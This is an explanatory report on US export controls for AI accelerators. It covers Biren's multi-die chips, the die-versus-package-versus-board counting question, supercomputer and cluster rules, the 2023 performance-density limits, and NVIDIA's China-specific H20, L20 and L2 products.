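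Biren's change worked only if the rule treated the whole package as one chip, so using small dies didn't help it escape the limit. A single-die BR100 with the same external links would also have passed. To escape by using small dies while keeping the same total performance, Biren would have needed at least four dies, each scoring 4,096, and a rule that counted them separately.

Counting by die would have penalised Biren for splitting its chip. Traffic between the two halves of a single large die stays on the silicon, and regulators don't measure it. Dividing the die turns some of that traffic into chip-to-chip communication, which would have counted under the 2022 test, so the fast link that helped the chip's engineering would have created a legal problem.

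If the limit applies to the whole package, the BR104 didn't need a trimmed link, because its 256 GB/s of BLink and 128 GB/s of PCIe total 384 GB/s, well below 600 GB/s. Its die still contains the circuits for the 896 GB/s link, but in a single-die package they have nothing to connect to. Whether BIS should count those circuits is a separate question from whether it should apply the limit per die or per package.

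### Could anyone verify the missing link?

SemiAnalysis objected that the US government had no way to confirm that Biren had disabled the eighth link. Chipmakers can disable part of a chip permanently, for example by burning out tiny fuses, or in software that they can later change. An inspector who tested one BR100 could tell whether the link worked that day, but not whether Biren could restore it or had disabled it on every other BR100.

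Under the phrase "programmable to have", the original 640 GB/s would still apply if Biren could turn the link back on through software, and the BR100 would need a licence. A permanent cut in bandwidth is harder to classify from the text alone, and SemiAnalysis found no guidance on inactive parts of a chip. In either case, the government would need to know how Biren had made the cut.

As with computing performance, exporters had to use the highest transfer rate that the maker claimed in its own literature, so the change to Biren's website mattered more than an ordinary correction. But Biren had already advertised the faster version, and the instruction doesn't cover figures that a maker later withdraws.

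Another objection is that a buyer could import single-die BR104s, which passed the test, and build BR100s from them. SemiAnalysis considered it plausible that Chinese packaging firms could take apart BR104 packages, recover the dies and join them in pairs. With modified packaging, they could also use the die-to-die link.

Repackaging the dies would be much harder than switching on a disabled link. The firm would have to remove each die from its interposer without damaging it, then mount it again with new connections. SemiAnalysis says that equipment from before 2010 could do this, but doesn't report a trial or estimate how many dies would survive. A regulator had reason to consider the risk, but the claim that repackaging could be done on a large scale rests on an engineering judgement.

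Using unpackaged wafers would avoid the need to take anything apart. TSMC often sends finished wafers to other companies for cutting and packaging, and SemiAnalysis noted that several Chinese firms could already assemble dies on an interposer. The 2022 rule included a note requiring exporters to assess wafers against the same parameters as other items in the category, once the function of their circuits was known. SemiAnalysis's claim that the US documents had no guidance on wafers was therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

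The note didn't remove the ambiguity over dies and packages, however. Biren's dies are still unpackaged on the wafer, so an exporter has no finished product whose internal links it could exclude. An exporter looking only at the wafer would see dies each with an 896 GB/s interface.

### TSMC stops production

In October 2022, Bloomberg's *China chip start-up shows key gap in Biden export curbs* reported that Biren had concluded it could continue to use TSMC. A few days later, Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) seemed to contradict this, reporting that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. SemiAnalysis called the earlier story false and criticised Bloomberg for relying on a single source each time.

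The two reports are compatible if the first described Biren's own legal conclusion and the second described TSMC's response. eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip* made them seem more contradictory by stating that both TSMC and Biren had found the chips to be below the limits. Bloomberg's account, as republished by the South China Morning Post, attributed that finding to Biren alone and said TSMC had not yet decided whether the products were over the threshold.

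TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules. BIS declined to discuss individual companies and said it expected all of them to comply, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Neither said publicly whether the package or the die counted as the chip under the limits.

Bloomberg's source linked the suspension to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100, which the United States had already told NVIDIA to stop exporting to China. Some of this information came from Biren itself, which announced on 9 September 2022 that its BR104 had beaten the A100 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Peddie, in *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*, called the timing strange, as the announcement came less than two weeks after that order.

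The legal test did not include benchmark results, so a chip could outperform the A100 and still be legal if its links were slow enough. TSMC still had good reason to be cautious, because continuing production risked making it part of a violation, while stopping meant losing only one small customer. The unresolved legal question therefore affected Biren much as a ban would have. Peddie wrote that Biren would have to prove that its chips were below the thresholds or obtain a US licence before production could resume.

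### Biren's later multi-die products

On 17 October 2023, the United States added Biren companies to the Entity List, which bars exporters from sending US-controlled goods to listed organisations without a licence. *Entity List Additions* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names Biren subsidiaries in Beijing, Guangzhou and Hangzhou among 13 Chinese additions and describes the group as acting contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS also dropped the bandwidth condition from its chip limits that month. Removing a BLink could no longer help Biren under either the listing or the revised limits.

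Biren then developed a simpler product, the BR106. TSMC allegedly didn't make it, and China's SMIC probably did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese AI GPU champ Biren preps for IPO at $2.19B valuation*. Biren had also stopped publishing performance figures, so outsiders could no longer do the calculation possible for the BR100. More recently, Jon Peddie Research's *Biren bets on China's AI silicon independence* reported that the company works only with domestic foundries and packaging firms.

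Biren nevertheless returned to the two-die design. A Chinese stockbroker's report, *壁仞科技 (06082)* (2026), describes the BR166 as two BR106 dies in one package, with twice the computing and memory performance of one. It gives the bandwidth between the dies as 896 GB/s in both directions combined, the same as the BR100's. Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* says the company had completed volume production of the BR106 and BR166 and was shipping them at scale.

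Biren designed the two-die BR100 before the US limits existed. By the time it was selling the BR166, the bandwidth condition was gone and a licence requirement applied to the company itself. The BR166 still used two dies, which suggests that size, yield and the ability to sell several products from one design were reason enough to split the chip.

Biren, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, gives an explanation for its next generation of chips that matches what Hong Zhou said in 2022. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* says that a flexible chiplet design will let it cover large-scale training, cloud services and smaller devices outside data centres. The annual results also list integrating multiple chiplets as a research priority. These documents are written for investors and don't discuss how the designs would score under US rules.

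Biren is now expanding the connections it once cut back, and says the second version of BLink can join up to 1,024 accelerators. Caixin's *Biren Unveils 1,024-GPU Optical Super Node Architecture* (2026) reports that the largest system will use optical components mounted on the accelerator boards. Smaller versions with 16 or 128 accelerators will use electrical links.

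## At which level does US export law add the pieces together?

US export law's main limit of 4,800 TPP applies to the combined total for all dies in a package. It is less clear whether it also applies to the total for separate packages on one board. It doesn't apply to the total for separate boards, even if the buyer will join them in one machine. Only a few rules about large systems take that total into account.

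### Where an integrated circuit ends

Entry 3A090 applies to integrated circuits, so what it covers depends on what that term includes. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* for the export regulations defines several types of integrated circuit and, separately, the assemblies that contain them, but it has no entry for "integrated circuit" by itself.

| Object | BIS's term | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
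| One die | Monolithic integrated circuit | Formed "in or on a single semiconducting piece of material" |
| Several dies on a shared base | Multichip integrated circuit | Two or more monolithic circuits "bonded to a common 'substrate'" |
| Bare dies combined with other parts | Hybrid integrated circuit | "Not normally capable of being disassembled" |
| A board with its chips | Electronic assembly | "Replaceable as an entity and normally capable of being disassembled" |

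A bare die is therefore an integrated circuit, and so is a package with several dies, which means a two-die package is one integrated circuit that contains two others. This doesn't cause a conflict under a TPP limit, because the package's total is never lower than that of a die inside it. It did cause one under the 2022 bandwidth condition, when Biren's package could pass even though each of its dies would have failed if tested alone.

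BIS also uses "integrated circuit" for packaged products in its definition of advanced memory chips, which mentions the "monolithic die, package, or stack comprising the DRAM integrated circuit". DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM.

The boundary of a multichip integrated circuit is less clear, because BIS defines "substrate" broadly. A substrate is "a sheet of base material", with or without wiring, that can hold integrated circuits or other components. This describes both the base inside a package and a printed circuit board. BIS doesn't define "bonded", but if soldering a package to a board counts as bonding, a board with two accelerators could be a multichip integrated circuit.

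### What the chip entries add up

Under the technical note to 3A090, exporters calculate TPP "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit". A package with two compute dies is a multichip integrated circuit, so its TPP includes the processing units on both dies. The formula for performance density supports this reading, because it uses the area of all the relevant logic dies on a chip, which would make little sense if a chip could have only one die.

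The note doesn't help with boards, because it explains what to add within an integrated circuit but not where the circuit ends.

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain integrated circuits, "any of which" reaches the limits in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this approach in its 2023 revision. An exporter therefore has to check each integrated circuit in a server separately. If a server has eight chips that each score 3,958, and each is a separate integrated circuit, none reaches 4,800, and their total of 31,664 doesn't matter under 4A090.

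### The disagreement over boards

In 2022, SemiAnalysis wrote that the new rule did not specify whether its limits applied to "die/chiplets or completed packages". A year later, CSET advised calculating TPP "at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board". On this reading, a maker can't avoid the limit by putting several small dies in a package or several small packages on a board. CSET added that the controls had worked this way since October 2022.

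CSET's legal argument, made in a footnote, is that the regulations define integrated circuits broadly enough to include several packages "bonded to a common printed circuit board substrate". The quoted wording closely follows BIS's definition of a multichip integrated circuit, except that CSET specifies that the substrate is a circuit board and that packages are bonded to it.

CSET is probably right about dies in a package. The general definitions count both the die and the package as integrated circuits, although, as SemiAnalysis pointed out, the new chip entry names neither. The definitions are in a different part of the regulations, so anyone who read only the new entry could easily miss this.

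The case for adding up packages on a board is weaker. CSET's reading fits the broad definition of a substrate, and it would help BIS stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. However, BIS has a separate term for a board, "electronic assembly", which means components, including integrated circuits, that are connected to perform a function and can normally be taken apart. If a board with two packages also counted as an integrated circuit, so would an ordinary computer motherboard with a soldered processor and a network chip. That would be strange, although two legal definitions can overlap.

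The definition of a hybrid integrated circuit also suggests that the dividing line is whether the product can be taken apart, since a hybrid circuit normally can't be and an electronic assembly can. But BIS's definition of a multichip integrated circuit has no such condition, which weakens this argument.

BIS has been more explicit in other rules when it wanted to count separate chips together. Its definition of a "microprocessor microcircuit" includes "chip sets" designed to work together as one microprocessor, and its foundry rules count transistors across the relevant dies "within the final package". BIS could have used similarly clear wording to apply the AI chip limit to whole boards. In 2023, it instead described 3A090 and 4A090 as depending on the performance of "a single chip", which is an unnatural way to refer to a board with four packages.

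Even if CSET is right, whether the packages are counted together might depend on how they are attached. A package soldered to a board is arguably bonded to it, but an accelerator card that slides into a slot is not. A maker could then avoid the board-level total by using removable cards, though the links would be slower.

The wording favours adding up the dies in a package but not separate packages on a board. The second conclusion is much less certain, so an exporter who relied on it to ship a board without a licence would be taking a real legal risk. CSET tells companies to get legal advice on how the controls apply to their products.

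### BIS guidance on the question

The instructions for licence applications come close to answering this question. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, applicants must report the total TPP of each export item, calculated by "adding the TPP for each integrated circuit". An exporter would report 126,656 TPP for a node with eight H100 SXM modules.

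The instruction implies that one item can contain several integrated circuits, each with its own TPP. This fits the view that packages on a board are separate circuits, but it doesn't rule out CSET's reading. A server can hold several boards, and the applicant could be calculating one total TPP for each board.

The instruction also applies only to exporters already applying for a licence. It lets BIS see how much computing power a shipment contains, which is useful when the government wants to limit quantities. It doesn't make eight chips that are each below the limit count as one chip above it.

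BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), published soon after the first rule, covers factories, US citizens who work with Chinese chipmakers, and encryption products, but not whether the limits apply to dies, packages or boards. One answer refers to electronic assemblies that "meet or exceed the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090". This could mean either that performance is added up across the whole assembly or that the assembly contains a chip over the limit, which is the test in 4A090.

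More recent guidance suggests that the limits apply to each circuit separately. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) describes the items covered as integrated circuits under paragraph 3A090.a and other products "containing such '.a' ICs". By this description, a controlled server contains at least one controlled chip. But BIS was answering a question about which control-list entries its guidance covered, not about a board with several smaller chips.

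Neither document settles the dispute. CSET cites a November 2023 briefing by a Commerce Department official on how to measure die area, but it cites no official statement on adding packages together. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a formal classification of its product. For a maker planning to sell a board with several chips just below the limit, that would be safer than relying on either reading.

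A US tariff from January 2026 uses the same TPP formula, so it offers some indirect evidence of how officials use the formula, though it can't settle what the export rules mean. According to the text republished by Gomsa (2026), the tariff covers logic integrated circuits, and articles containing them, whose TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100 and whose memory bandwidth also falls within set ranges. Two circuits with the H100's TPP would total 31,664, which is above both TPP ranges, so the ranges make more sense for individual accelerators than for boards that carry several.

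### Three ways to arrange the same pieces

The readings give different results for the quarter-size H100 from earlier examples, which has a TPP of 3,958. The table applies only the 4,800 TPP limit, but a die as efficient as the H100's would still need a licence under the density limit added in 2023.

| Product | Each die counted separately | Each package counted separately | Everything on a board added together |
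|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies in one package | 3,958: below | 7,916: above | 7,916: above |
| Four single-die packages soldered to one board | 3,958: below | 3,958: below | 15,832: above |
| Eight boards, each with one single-die package | 3,958: below | 3,958: below | 3,958: below |

On the best reading of the rules, the two-die package needs a licence. Its dies are bonded to a common base, so the package is a multichip integrated circuit with a TPP of 7,916. It would still need one if the maker slowed the link between the dies, since TPP doesn't depend on link speed.

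For the four packages, the answer depends on whether CSET is right. If the board is a multichip integrated circuit, it has the same TPP as a whole H100 and needs a licence. If it is only an electronic assembly, the exporter checks each package separately, and none reaches a TPP of 4,800. A BIS ruling would matter most for this arrangement, because the buyer would receive the packages already connected.

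The eight separate boards stay below the limit even on CSET's reading. Once the buyer connects them, they match the combined peak performance of two H100s, although slower communication between them would make them less useful. The seller could also install them in a server before shipping it. As long as they are removable cards, the server contains no integrated circuit over the limit, so 4A090 doesn't apply either.

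The seller's knowledge could still matter, because some export controls depend on who will use a product or what they will use it for. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and it can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. But knowing that a customer will connect eight boards doesn't change the TPP of any of them, so the knowledge matters only if another control makes the combined system or the customer relevant.

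### The rule for supercomputers

The best example of US export law adding the pieces together is the control on supercomputers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded in the same October 2022 rule that introduced the chip limit. The control can require a licence for items destined for a supercomputer in China, including chips that fall below the 3A090 limit. Its performance threshold applies to the whole machine, so the size of each chip does not matter.

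BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with either of these total capacities:

at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision

at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision

A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. The computing power must fit within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). BIS gives the example of racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, 400 of which would fill the space. The volume can include gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

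An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,490 of them reach 100 petaflops. Splitting each chip into quarters brings no advantage, because the resulting 5,970 or so pieces have the same total performance.

However, a single server of small boards falls far below the threshold. The eight boards in the earlier example would have 0.134 petaflops of 64-bit performance, about 1/750 of the threshold.

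BIS also describes a typical supercomputer as a system of several racks with "thousands of closely coupled compute cores", connected in parallel by a network. The machine can use shared memory, separate memories or both. An ordinary AI cluster can therefore qualify as a supercomputer even though each accelerator has its own memory.

BIS doesn't define "closely coupled" or set a minimum bandwidth or maximum delay. Elsewhere in the same list, it distinguishes "tightly coupled, closely coupled or loosely coupled" computer designs without explaining the difference. The description also begins with "typically", which makes it harder to treat close coupling as a strict requirement. Two groups of accelerators in neighbouring buildings, connected by optical fibre, could operate as one system, but it is unclear whether BIS would count them together.

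A bigger omission from the supercomputer definition, for AI, is low-precision arithmetic. Developers train and run models largely with 16-bit, 8-bit or smaller numbers. Suppose a company installs 3,200 accelerators, eight in each of 400 racks. The system stays below both thresholds if each accelerator performs fewer than 31 trillion 64-bit operations and 62 trillion 32-bit operations per second, even if its 8-bit performance is many times higher. A maker who splits an AI chip and also leaves out most of its high-precision circuits could therefore avoid both the per-chip limits and the supercomputer control.

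### Totals across shipments

BIS has also experimented with limits on the total computing power sent to a customer. In January 2025, it announced a framework covering "large clusters" of advanced chips and the most advanced AI models. Regulations from March 2025 included a related licence exception, which let exporters ship certain controlled products without applying for an individual licence but limited the TPP each customer could receive per year.

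The counting method was much broader than the one in 3A090. BIS added up all eligible products that a customer received in a calendar year, "in all shipments from all exporters and reexporters". It treated the company's ultimate parent as the customer, so dividing an order among subsidiaries wouldn't have lowered the total. Exporters also had to notify BIS of a shipment totaling 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

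Even this method wouldn't have covered the eight small boards. Exporters need a licence exception only for products that would otherwise require a licence, and the boards wouldn't require one under the chip limit. As with the November 2026 limit on data centres, the chip-level test determines which products count towards the total.

### An older rule for boards designed to be combined

Export officials had dealt with a similar problem in ordinary computers long before the AI chip limits. Entry 4A003 controls digital computers by adjusted peak performance (APP), the 2006 measure that replaced one the Bureau of Industry and Security had used since 1991. APP counts only floating-point operations at 64 bits or more. It adds up the processors after multiplying each one's peak speed by a weighting factor:

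APP = sum of (64-bit operations per second × weighting factor)

The factor is 0.9 for vector processors, which have built-in instructions for working on long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. At 0.3, one H100 has an APP of about 20 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second).

Paragraph 4A003.c of the 2006 version also controlled electronic assemblies designed for "enhancing performance by aggregation of processors" beyond the computer limit. Under a note to the paragraph, this applied to assemblies that were each below the limit when shipped unconnected. An earlier version, based on the older performance measure, had a similar provision for combining "computing elements".

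The computer limit at the time was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Suppose a company sold boards with an APP of 0.5 each, designed to work in groups of four. Each board was below the limit, but a group had an APP of 2.0, so a board could need a licence even when shipped alone. BIS excluded boards designed for products whose largest possible configuration stayed within the limit. Because the test was the most powerful machine the design allowed, a seller couldn't avoid the licence requirement by leaving the final assembly to the buyer.

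3A090 and 4A090 don't add small AI boards together in this way. The older entry can't simply fill that gap, because APP ignores operations below 64 bits. Accelerators built only for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic have a combined APP of zero, however many a buyer connects.

The design requirement also leaves room for dispute. Under BIS's current definition of "specially designed", a component can escape control if its maker developed it as a general-purpose product. The maker must show this with documents from the time of development, such as design records, marketing plans or contracts. A board with its own high-speed connector for joining seven others would be hard to defend as general-purpose, while one that uses a standard PCIe slot and an ordinary network would be easier.

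BIS could write a similar provision using TPP, but nearly all data-centre accelerators are designed to work in groups. If the control covered every accelerator that could be combined into a group above 4,800 TPP, even very small accelerators would need licences. BIS would have to choose a higher limit for the group, or specify how many boards and what kinds of links count.

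## What did the 2023 performance-density limit stop, and what does it still miss?

The density limit that the United States introduced in October 2023 removed most of the benefit of dividing a powerful AI chip into a few smaller ones. If a maker cuts a chip into equal pieces, each piece has the same performance per square millimetre as the whole, so a limit on that ratio applies to the pieces too. But a chip with a TPP below 1,600 stays outside 3A090 at any density, and an H100 divided into ten equal pieces would put each piece just under that threshold.

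### The October 2023 thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by applicable die area, the total area in square millimetres of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a raised channel, and chipmakers use them in logic processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) kept the 4,800 limit on TPP alone and added lower TPP limits that apply only above a certain density.

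| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip sent to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 3A090.b, first band | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notification |
| 3A090.b, second band | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notification |

The notification is part of a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China before the first shipment, and BIS has 25 calendar days to decide whether to require a licence application. BIS looks at the quantity and the customer as well as the chip, so it can object to a large order for a chip it would allow in small numbers.

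Taken together, the four tests leave three ways for a data-centre chip to stay outside 3A090:

- a TPP below 1,600, at any density
- a TPP below 2,400, with a density below 3.2
- a TPP below 4,800, with a density below 1.6

BIS said it wanted to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to match a restricted one. It could have done this by lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips, but CSET thinks officials probably considered that too broad, because it would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Performance density separates newer chips from older ones because better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area.

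BIS's explanation for the density threshold is about people buying separate chips, and the TPP limit already counted dies in one package together. This casts doubt on the claim in *US expands curbs to stop China's chiplet advancement and some DUV acquisition* (Hsiao, 2023) that the threshold was aimed at chiplets, which Chinese companies were eager to develop. A density limit matters for chiplets mainly when the maker sells them in separate packages.

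In its document, BIS told a commenter that it was retaining the transfer-rate limit that Biren had designed around, but the new thresholds contain no such limit. CSET and Hsiao both report that BIS removed it, so the reply was probably a drafting error.

The thresholds appear to be unchanged as of late 2026. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which summarises a February 2025 correction to 3A090, lists the same three TPP levels. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists no change to the performance limits.

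In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed how it treats chips above the limits, introducing case-by-case review of exports to China for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. The H100's TPP is 15,832, well below that threshold. A seller who might get a licence for the whole chip has less reason to split it.

### Why cutting up a chip doesn't change its density

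Suppose a maker cuts a chip into N equal parts. Each part has 1/N of the TPP and 1/N of the area:

density of each part = (TPP ÷ N) ÷ (area ÷ N) = TPP ÷ area

Splitting a design into equal parts reduces performance and die area by the same factor, so the performance density stays the same. For example, Biren's two-die BR100 and single-die BR104 both have a density of about 15.3.

The H100's performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The table shows what happens if the maker divides the chip into equal dies and sells each in its own package.

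| Number of pieces | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Density | Result for a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Over both limits in 3A090.a |
| 2 | 7,916 | 407 | 19.4 | Over both limits |
| 4 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | Over the density limit only |
| 9 | 1,759 | 90 | 19.4 | Over the density limit only |
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | Outside 3A090 |

Four pieces would be enough if the only limit were a TPP of 4,800. The density test raises the number to ten, because with four to nine pieces, each piece still has a TPP above 1,600 and a density more than three times the limit.

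Unequal pieces don't help either. A maker could put most of the cache on one die and most of the computing circuits on another, which would give the two dies different densities. But the density of the whole chip is the average of the densities of its pieces, weighted by area:

density of the whole = sum of (piece's share of the area × piece's density)

A chip's performance density is the area-weighted average of its pieces' densities, so at least one piece must be as dense as the original chip or denser. Dividing an H100 therefore can't bring every piece below 5.92. Splitting it avoids the limit only if the dense pieces are small enough to fall below the TPP floor.

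Real pieces would have a slightly lower performance density than calculated, because each needs extra circuits to link it to the others. If those circuits added 10% to the area, the density would fall from 19.4 to 17.7, which would not change the result.

### What the floor leaves open

To avoid needing a licence, the ten small pieces have to stay in separate packages. Putting all ten in one package brings the TPP back to 15,832, and even two together have a TPP of about 3,170 and a density of 19.4, which is enough to require a licence. If CSET is right that packages on the same board also count together, the packages would need separate boards too.

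How well the pieces would work together depends on the bandwidth between them. In the transformer layer from the earlier example, each of ten pieces would send about 242 megabytes in the two exchanges. If every piece had as much NVLink bandwidth as a whole H100, the exchanges would add 0.54 milliseconds to 6.7 milliseconds of computing, and the group would run at about 93% of the speed of an undivided H100. If the ten pieces had to share one H100's bandwidth, the exchanges would take 5.4 milliseconds and the speed would fall to 55%.

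Memory would also cost more. An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, while ten packages with their own HBM would need at least ten. The extra stacks would give the ten packages more total memory bandwidth than one H100, which is useful for running language models, but the stacks, packages and links would all add to the cost. Replacing a server with eight H100s would take 80 packages.

So the floor makes splitting expensive and awkward but doesn't rule it out. It isn't clear whether splitting will matter more or less over time. Blackwell Ultra has a TPP of 60,000, so a maker would need 38 pieces to get each below 1,600, and communication among 38 is much harder than among ten. But a chip just under the floor needs less silicon with each generation. It takes about 82 square millimetres at the H100's density, and about 43 at Blackwell Ultra's if that package's two dies total 1,600 square millimetres.

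A lower floor would force designers to split a chip into more pieces. With a floor of 800 TPP, an H100 would have to become 20 packages. But BIS would then cover many more ordinary products, which was the original problem with a low TPP limit.

### Which silicon counts

Performance density is performance divided by area, so a maker can lower it by increasing the area as well as by reducing the performance. The result therefore depends heavily on which silicon counts toward the area. The main guidance on this is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (December 2023).

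BIS counts the whole area of each logic die, including any SRAM, the fast memory used for caches. This is practical because anyone who can measure a die's edges can work out its area without knowing what each part does. It also favours designs with large caches, because a maker who has to add area can get some use from it by filling it with SRAM, which keeps more data close to the computing circuits.

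The same choice favours chips with disabled circuits. A block that the maker has switched off adds nothing to the TPP but still takes up die area. On this reading, a large die with most of its performance removed has a low density even though its transistors are as advanced as before, so density becomes a poor guide to how advanced the manufacturing process is.

When a maker stacks logic dies, BIS counts the area of every layer. Two stacked dies therefore have the same performance density as the same two dies placed side by side, which seems right because they contain the same silicon. If BIS counted only the area that the stack covers, the stacked dies would appear to have twice the density.

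BIS leaves HBM out of the die area because it is memory, not logic. If HBM counted, the density limit would hardly affect AI chips. For example, if each of the H100's five stacks held eight memory dies of 100 square millimetres, they would add 4,000 square millimetres and lower the density from 19.4 to 3.3 without any change to the processor.

BIS doesn't say whether a separate die that contains only SRAM counts toward the die area used to calculate performance density. It counts SRAM on a logic die but excludes HBM. A separate SRAM die would be made with the same kind of process as a logic die, but BIS's reason for excluding HBM would apply to it too. A maker planning to stack a large cache on a processor would want an answer before relying on the added area to lower the chip's performance density.

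BIS also excludes chiplets with planar transistors, the flatter type used in older processes, from the die area it uses to calculate performance density. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. But the exclusion also raises the calculated density of chips that companies split for ordinary engineering reasons, if some of the chiplets are planar.

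Circuits for memory connections and external links often gain little from the newest process, so it can make sense to put them on a separate chiplet made with an older one. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,500 and a single die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5.6, just below the limit. If the maker moves 200 square millimetres of connection circuits to a planar chiplet, whose area isn't counted, the total falls to 600 and the density rises to 7.5. The chip now needs a full licence even though its capabilities haven't changed.

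The performance-density formula divides by applicable die area, which is zero for chips made entirely with planar transistors. BIS doesn't explain how to treat such chips in its answers on die area. This gap is unlikely to matter much for the most powerful accelerators, which need newer processes to be competitive.

### Is it worth adding area?

The smallest counted area that keeps a chip below a density limit is its TPP divided by that limit. For a chip just under 4,800:

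4,800 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 811 square millimetres

A maker who wants to stay just below both limits in 3A090.a needs a total die area almost as large as the H100's. That can be one die, close to the largest that one exposure can print, or several smaller dies.

Even then, the chip is still in 3A090.b, so an exporter has to notify BIS before sending it to China. To leave 3A090 altogether, it would need a density below 1.6 and a counted area of more than 3,000 square millimetres, the area of nearly four H100 dies. The area a chip needs to stay outside 3A090 doubles at a TPP of 2,400, from 750 square millimetres just below that level to 1,500 just above it.

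The next table compares three ways to provide one H100's worth of peak performance for data centres. "Padding" means adding counted area without adding performance.

| Design | Area of each piece (mm²) | Total area (mm²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces, padded to a density of 5.92 | 669 | 2,674 | At the edge of 3A090.b: notification |
| 7 pieces, padded to a density of 3.2 | 707 | 4,948 | At the edge of 3A090 |
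| 10 pieces, no padding | 81 | 814 | Outside 3A090 |

The four padded pieces use 3.3 times as much silicon as the H100, and the seven use about six times as much. They cost more mainly because fewer dies fit on each wafer. If the padding is blank, a defect in it does no harm, so the yield should fall less than it would for a die of that size filled with circuitry.

Whether the empty die area is worth paying for depends on how much of the product's price is silicon, because it doesn't raise the cost of the memory, packaging or links. A company with plenty of foundry capacity and a high profit margin might accept the waste, but one that struggles to get enough wafers probably wouldn't.

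For a new design, ten unpadded pieces look better than seven padded ones. They need a sixth of the silicon and only three more packages, although communication would be somewhat slower. A company that already has a large die in production can instead reduce that die's performance and avoid the time and expense of designing a new one.

### NVIDIA's H20, L20 and L2

NVIDIA seems to have taken the second approach. In November 2023, a few weeks after BIS published the new limits, the trade press reported specifications for the H20, L20 and L2, three NVIDIA data-centre products for China. The figures below are approximate because they are calculated from those specifications and the usual estimates of die size.

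| Product | Die area (mm²) | TPP | Density | Ceiling on TPP for a die of this size to stay outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 |
| L20 | 609 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 1,949 |
| L2 | 295 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 |

NVIDIA's H20, L20 and L2 are each within 4% of the highest TPP that the rule allows for their die. The H20 is just below the TPP threshold of 2,400, the L20 is just below the performance-density threshold of 3.2, and the L2 is just below the lowest TPP that the rule covers. Three products this close to three different thresholds are strong evidence that NVIDIA designed them around the rule.

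The H20 does not involve splitting. It uses the same die design as the H100 but has about 15% of its peak performance, and BIS counts the whole die when calculating performance density, which lowers the H20's figure. A buyer needs seven H20s to exceed the peak performance of one H100, and those seven contain about 5,700 square millimetres of logic silicon. This is close to what the density limit was meant to achieve. Chinese customers could still buy computing power without a licence under 3A090, but each unit of it took far more silicon and more packages.

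The limit did not restrict memory, however, because neither TPP nor performance density includes it. NVIDIA could therefore give the H20 faster memory than the H100's. BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its rules for China.

The L2 shows that there is a market for products below the floor. It has about a tenth of an H100's TPP, but it is a single PCIe card without NVLink and would be slow at work that requires constant communication with other accelerators.

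NVIDIA's earlier L4 card has the same die design as the L2, but a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6. That TPP is well below 4,800, so the L4 needs a full licence only because of the density test. To get from the L4 to the L2, NVIDIA had to give up about a fifth of the card's performance. This modest loss illustrates that the rule has the least effect on chips that were already small.

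### Chips that aren't meant for data centres

The density test applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. A note to 3A090 exempts other chips with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density. Those at 4,800 or above are covered but qualify for the notification procedure. CSET gives the example of NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming chip, which an exporter could send to China after notifying BIS, and to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam without notifying it.

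BIS added the exemption so that the new thresholds wouldn't cover more and more consumer products. Gaming chips also get denser with each generation, and many could exceed a fixed density limit by the end of the decade.

The exemption leaves a gap because it depends on the use the maker intended, and a buyer can use the chip for something else. A company could fill a data centre with gaming cards, each with a TPP of 4,000 and a density far above 5.92, and 3A090 itself wouldn't apply to them. BIS has other controls on who may receive a product and for what purpose.

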